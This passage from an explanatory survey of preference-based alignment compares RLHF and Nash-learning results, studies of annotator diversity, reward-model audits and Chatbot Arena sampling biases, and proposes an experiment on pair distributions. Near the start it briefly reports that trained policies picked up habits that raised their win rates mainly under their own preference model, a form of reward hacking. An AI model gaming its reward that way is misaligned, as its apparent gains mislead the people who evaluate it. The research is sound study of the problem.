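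The advantage over RLHF also depends on the judge. By the preference measure used in training, which includes the KL penalty, the best version beat RLHF 76.9% of the time and self-play beat RLHF 74.1% of the time. With PaLM 2 as the judge, those win rates were 59.8% and 48.9%. The penalty in the training measure accounts for part of the difference, but the policies had probably also learned some habits that raised their win rates mainly under the preference model they trained against.

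The version in the bottom row of the table maximises the win rate against the supervised policy, so it isn't really a Nash method. A Bradley–Terry fit would rank responses by the same quantity if the supervised policy had generated the data, yet RLHF beat this version 85% of the time. A likely reason is that a win rate can't exceed 100%. Once a policy beats the supervised policy 94% of the time, as this one did, it has little left to gain, whereas a Bradley–Terry score can keep rising. So two methods with closely related goals can differ more than RLHF and the best Nash version did.

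Munos and colleagues say they did not aim to show that one method is superior, and that the methods are hard to compare fairly because they rely on different learned models. Their preference model agreed with human choices about 78% of the time at its best, against 76% for the reward model. This small difference suggests that one score per summary already captures most of what the data can predict, at least for the clear-cut pairs in their test set. If so, RLHF and Nash training have similar targets on this task, and the 59.8% may reflect better optimisation more than a better solution concept.

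### The missing test

None of these experiments changes the pair distribution and then compares how much the RLHF and Nash policies change. Pásztor and colleagues estimated their preference function once, from a fixed dataset, and used it for both training and scoring. Their results show how well each method optimises a given preference function, but not whether a different set of comparisons would have led to the same policy. Munos and colleagues also used a single dataset for all their policies.

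A direct test could work as follows:

1. Take a fixed set of prompts and responses, and a population whose preferences on every pair are known.
2. Build several datasets of equal size from the same responses and the same population, changing only how often each pair appears. One could compare all pairs equally often, another could compare most responses with a stock answer, and a third could leave some pairs out.
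3. For each dataset, fit a reward model and a preference model of the same size. Train an RLHF policy on the first and a Nash policy on the second, and match their KL divergence from the reference policy.
4. Redraw each dataset several times with the same pair frequencies and repeat the training.
5. Measure how much the policies differ between pair distributions, and subtract how much they differ between redraws. Score all policies with the known preferences, never with the fitted models.

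The redraws matter because a Nash policy also changes with sampling error. Example 2 shows what to expect. A is the Condorcet winner there, and the Bradley–Terry fit puts it first only if A and B make up more than about 64% of the comparisons. Suppose a random member of the population makes each comparison, there is no penalty, and the Nash policy uses the observed win rates. The share of datasets that lead each method to write only A is then approximately:

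| Comparisons | Share that compare A with B | RLHF | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | One third | 1% | 80% |
| 300 | 80% | 80% | 77% |
| 3,000 | One third | 0% | over 99% |
| 3,000 | 80% | over 99% | over 99% |

With 300 comparisons, two datasets with the same pair frequencies often lead to different Nash policies, and changing the frequencies makes little further difference. Changing them affects RLHF policies far more, and this difference between the two methods is clearer with ten times as much data. The table assumes that every pair appears, so the test should also measure what happens when some pairs are missing.

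The test also needs a control population whose preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. For this population, neither policy should depend on how often each pair is compared, as long as there is enough data and the compared pairs connect all the responses. If the RLHF policies still change with the pair frequencies, the cause must be something other than the population's preferences, such as incomplete training or a reward model that is too small.

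A mixed design would help to find the source of any difference between the RLHF and Nash policies. A developer can convert a reward model's score gaps into win rates and train a Nash policy on the resulting preference model. If that policy changes with the pair distribution as much as the RLHF policy does, the dependence comes from fitting scores rather than from how the policy is optimised.

The five-attribute population would be convenient to start with, because its preferences are known for any pair of responses. The experiments on HelpSteer2 used about 4,000 GPU-hours for 81 combinations of methods and settings, or about 50 GPU-hours each. Testing four pair distributions, two methods and two dataset sizes, with five redraws of each combination, would require 80 runs and about the same amount of computing. This population rewards short, empty replies, so the test would need a safeguard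 such as a minimum standard of helpfulness. A smaller version could use human annotators. Ten responses to each of 50 prompts would give 2,250 pairs, and 100 people judging every pair would provide 225,000 comparisons from which to draw the datasets.

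## Studies of annotators and released models

The training experiments took the annotators' preferences as given. Different annotators might have answered differently, and even a small difference can reverse which response a policy favors. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of an equally large group prefer response A to response B. Group membership then explains only 1% of the variation in people's choices, but the majority in each group prefers a different response. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference policy that writes A and B equally often, RLHF produces a policy that writes A 88% of the time if it uses the first group's comparisons and 12% of the time if it uses the second group's.

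### Who answers, and which model wins

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They matched the British and American samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, and ran 33 smaller national studies to balance the other world regions. All participants spoke English, and the sample still leaned towards White, Western and educated people.

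The researchers asked each participant for six conversations: two on any topic, two about personal values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses.

Rankings of the 21 models varied with the participants' location. Llama-7b fell seven places among participants from Asia, Mistral-7b rose seven among those from Africa, and PaLM 2 fell four among Americans. These examples were selected from many combinations of model and group, so chance probably explains part of the shifts. Even random samples of 100 participants often differed on which of the top ten models was best. Rankings also varied by topic. Zephyr-7b did well on controversial subjects but not in open conversation, and Claude 2 showed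 the opposite pattern.

Participants chose their own prompts, so some differences between groups may reflect what people asked about. To limit this, Kirk and colleagues ranked the models on a subset with equal numbers of each conversation type. They also found that people who asked nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists, still disagreed about the answers.

A further analysis tested how well a model chosen by one group suits other people. The researchers repeatedly drew samples of American participants and selected the model that each sample rated highest on average. Larger samples generally made better choices. Samples of 100 men made worse choices for the whole population than representative samples of 100 did. Samples of 100 white participants made better choices for the whole population than representative samples did, but worse choices for non-white participants.

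No model suited everyone. When the most popular model among Americans was one of the four offered, it was the participant's first choice only 45% of the time.

### Differences within countries

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey that used the same prompts in every country. It surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help with public speaking, and chose one of four answers to each. Two answers represented opposing values, a third balanced those values, and the fourth was the default answer of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta.

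Most of the prompts covered two dimensions that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

On these prompts, preferences on both dimensions varied widely within each country, but the five national distributions looked much alike. The World Values Survey finds larger national differences, but its questions are about God, abortion and national pride, and people's views on those subjects may have little to do with the travel tips they like.

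One large national difference was in how often participants chose the default Llama answer: 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The main analysis excludes these choices because the default usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, which would have given that side two of the four options. The American results therefore rest on the roughly 39% of choices in which participants chose another answer. Participants may also have liked the default for its style, so its popularity is weak evidence of their values.

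Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 chat models. In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular-rational and self-expression side, where only 41% of the human scores fell. The human scores exclude every choice of the default answer, so the other 59% of people don't necessarily dislike what the models write.

### How similar candidates hide disagreement

Developers often sample the candidate responses for a preference dataset from models like these. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people want an answer that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If the model writes only secular answers, the two groups may agree on every pair they see. The dataset then doesn't record their disagreement, and the comparisons don't determine how a religious answer should score.

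Averaged across models, a set of four sampled responses to a prompt included a traditional response only 15% of the time and a survival response 30% of the time. If every response had the same independent chance of being traditional, about 4% of responses would be traditional, and only about 8% of pairs would compare a traditional response with a different kind. Sampling words more randomly didn't reliably produce a wider range of values.

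The researchers prompted one model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values, which makes a second response of the same kind less likely. This method, which they call negatively correlated sampling, raised the share of sets with a traditional response to 60% and the share with a survival response to 53%.

To see whether this affects training, Zhang and colleagues took the PRISM prompts and built three datasets with different candidates. A judge based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, always chose the response closest to a given value. The table gives the results of supervised training followed by DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, as win rates over the original model on that value:

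| Value the judge favoured | Independent samples from one model | Responses from 21 models | Varied responses from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

The judge's goal is the same across each row, so the differences within a row come from the candidate responses. This is direct evidence that the choice of responses can determine whether a model learns a preference at all. Using 21 models instead of one helped with traditional and survival values, but much less than prompting a single model for varied responses.

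The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results, so the test measures whether a model can learn a value, not whether people like the trained model. The gains weren't universal. When the researchers put example responses in the prompt instead of training the 8-billion-parameter model, varied candidates gave a 43% win rate for survival values, compared with 49% for responses from 21 models.

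Varied candidates don't remove the dependence on the pair distribution, either, because every other response now faces traditional ones more often.

Zhang and colleagues used the new sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, by contrast, contain 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators, 28 of whom supplied most of them.

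At least ten annotators answered each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, whereas Anthropic's data and PRISM have one annotator per prompt. Ten answers can show that annotators disagree, but they are often too few to determine which side is larger.

### Training on different groups' answers

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, measured how much differences between groups of raters carry over into a trained model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate model responses to prompts about gender, with all groups rating responses from the same pool. Each person rated five responses on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, which gave 27,375 ratings.

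Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, which normally estimates changes in the odds of a higher rating. If that is what they measure, a 44% increase in the odds would raise a 50% chance of a higher rating to 59%.

The researchers then trained separate models with DPO on equal numbers of ratings from each group. They repeated this with seven base models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and had GPT-4o mini score the results:

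| Groups compared | Quality scored | Difference between the models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

Ali and colleagues describe these three differences as roughly three to five percentage points. All are statistically significant but small compared with the effect of training itself. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between the models trained on women's and men's ratings.

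The method of combining ratings also mattered more than the group. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when the researchers kept every rating, by 0.229 when they averaged the ratings of each response, by 0.158 when they took the majority rating, and by 0.039 when they kept only responses on which all raters agreed. The last fall may be the smallest because so few labels remained. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, which would leave only about 260 of the 1,761. The number of labels probably doesn't explain the gap between averaging and majority voting, since both leave at most one label per response.

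People within the same group disagreed a great deal. Within each group, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.33 and 0.44. This and the small differences between the trained models suggest that opinions vary more within these groups than between them, but they don't test this directly because the agreement scores and the model differences are on different scales.

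The use of GPT-4o mini as the judge makes the results harder to interpret. Conservative and Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberal and white participants did, but the models trained on those higher ratings scored lower on it. One possible explanation is that lenient ratings correct fewer faults during training. Another is that GPT-4o mini's scoring of emotional awareness is closer to that of the liberal and white participants. Its scores agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but the experts' judgments may not represent those of other groups.

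The InstructGPT test on held-out contractors was an early check of whether preferences carry over to new people. If all the contractors shared a preference that most users don't, predicting it correctly would still have counted as a success. The result therefore supports transfer to similar contractors, but not to other populations.

### Audits of released models

Researchers can also start from a finished model and ask whose opinions it resembles. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) audited seven open reward models with questions from American opinion surveys and from PRISM. Each model scored every possible answer to a question. Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match).

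The overall match between a model's responses and people's depended mainly on the model, and on PRISM it ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 for all respondents together. The ranking of groups by how well models matched them was more stable, with an average rank correlation between models of 0.67 on the American surveys. In those surveys, the models best matched people from the South with less formal education. Rankings of income groups were the most consistent between models, with a correlation of 0.91, while rankings of citizens and non-citizens were hardly consistent, with a correlation of 0.05.

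The order could be stable even if the models don't share those groups' values. Suppose a reward model gives two answers equal scores, so the formula assigns each 50%. A group that splits 55 to 45 then gets a match of 0.95, while a group that splits 90 to 10 gets 0.60, whichever answer it favours. If the scores are fairly even, groups with more internal disagreement will tend to match every model better.

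Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that a skew in a reward model can come from pretraining as well as from annotators. They studied ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama. They used each model to score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

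In earlier work with this method, a reward model based on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest and one based on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across 54 versions of the question, Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships and Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, conventionally a small to medium effect.

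Christian and colleagues traced the pattern to the language models that developers had used to build the reward models. Before any reward training, Llama already gave relatively higher probabilities to achievement words, and Gemma to relationship words. They also trained their own reward models on identical data, and the difference persisted.

The result makes sense because a limited number of comparisons constrains a network's scores mainly for responses similar to those in the data. Its scores for other responses depend more on the base model it started from. Preference datasets probably contain few one-word answers to such questions, so this test may show the base model's influence at its strongest.

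Chat models go through more stages of training, which makes the source of a skew even harder to find. Developers fine-tune them on example answers, often use comparisons labelled by other models, and add instructions at deployment. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) cites Sorensen and colleagues (2024) for the finding that models reflect values across countries better before this later training than after it. That would be evidence against the later training as a whole, but wouldn't show which stage was responsible.

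An audit's results can also depend on the language of its prompts. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, some of the 21 chat models moved towards traditional and survival values when the researchers prompted them in Hindi. An audit in English alone would have missed this shift.

Ali and colleagues changed whose ratings they used and kept the base models and training method fixed, so they could attribute differences to the ratings. Usually only the developer of a commercial model can run such a test on it.

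### Uneven sampling on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to the Chatbot Arena leaderboard enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard ranks models rather than training them, but its Bradley–Terry scores, like fitted rewards, can depend on which pairs people compare.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about two million of these votes and 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, about ten times the highest rate for models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. OpenAI and Google received an estimated 20.4% and 19.2% of all the data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

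Despite these disparities, Singh and colleagues recommend a method that deliberately samples pairs unevenly, which the operators themselves had proposed. It reduces sampling error by directing votes towards pairs with few comparisons or uncertain results.

Singh and colleagues found that the operators had quietly retired 205 of the 243 models, although the official list of retired models contained only 47. They argue that removing models can also make the rankings less reliable by violating the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model. For instance, an old model and a new one may never meet, so their relative scores depend on a chain of other opponents. If visitors' prompts change in the meantime, the comparisons in that chain no longer measure the same thing.

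The leaderboard also allowed some companies to test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and a company published the highest score, that score would on average be about two standard errors too high. This error comes from selection, so uniform sampling would not remove it.

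Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They raised their concerns with the operators in November 2024. By their account, the operators responded in December with a public policy committing to a consistent sampling rate. Singh and colleagues say they still saw disparities afterwards.

The voters and their prompts matter too. When Kirk and colleagues applied their ranking method to PRISM and Chatbot Arena data, OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly lower on PRISM, while open models such as Zephyr-7b ranked higher. The PRISM participants were more diverse, but they also discussed more controversial topics and saw shorter answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who the participants were.

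### From one population to another

A Nash policy's guarantee holds only for the population whose preferences define the policy. Brodkey and colleagues assume that the people who supply comparisons are sampled independently from the model's future users.

Suppose a share $s$ of users belongs to groups that nobody asked, and the annotators represent the other users perfectly. Let $\pi$ be the exact Nash policy for the annotators, without a penalty. No response beats it more than half the time among people like them, so for any response $y$

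$$p_{\text{users}}(y\succ\pi)=(1-s)\,p_{\text{asked}}(y\succ\pi)+s\,p_{\text{missing}}(y\succ\pi)\;\le\;\frac{1-s}{2}+s=\frac{1+s}{2}$$

If 20% of users are missing from the annotator pool, some response could beat the policy's up to 60% of the time among all users, and every time among the missing users. Both limits are reached if the annotators are evenly split between two responses, the policy always writes one, and all the missing users prefer the other.

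Reweighting can help if a group is present in the data but underrepresented. A developer who knows each annotator's group can weight the answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of users, but this increases sampling error. Suppose 20 of 1,000 annotators belong to a group that makes up 20% of users. Each of those 20 must count ten times, so the views of a fifth of the users are estimated from only 20 people. The weighted result is about as precise as one from 377 annotators drawn in the right proportions.

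Group labels matter less when most disagreement lies within groups. In the example with 55% and 45% support for A, changing the mix of the two groups from 50:50 to 70:30 raises overall support only from 50% to 52%. That could still decide a close majority, but no weighting of these groups can raise support above 55%. Reweighting also assumes that a group's annotators resemble its other members, which may not be true of people who sign up for paid online studies.

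Reweighting can't make a preference dataset represent people whose answers were never collected. PRISM's participants all speak English, for example, so a developer who wants to represent people who don't has to recruit them. The developer should expect the new answers to change the preference function in ways that can't be predicted from the existing data.

New annotators also need suitable responses to compare. In Zhang and colleagues' example, recruiting more religious annotators would reveal little about how they want a model to reply to a bereaved user if every candidate response were secular.
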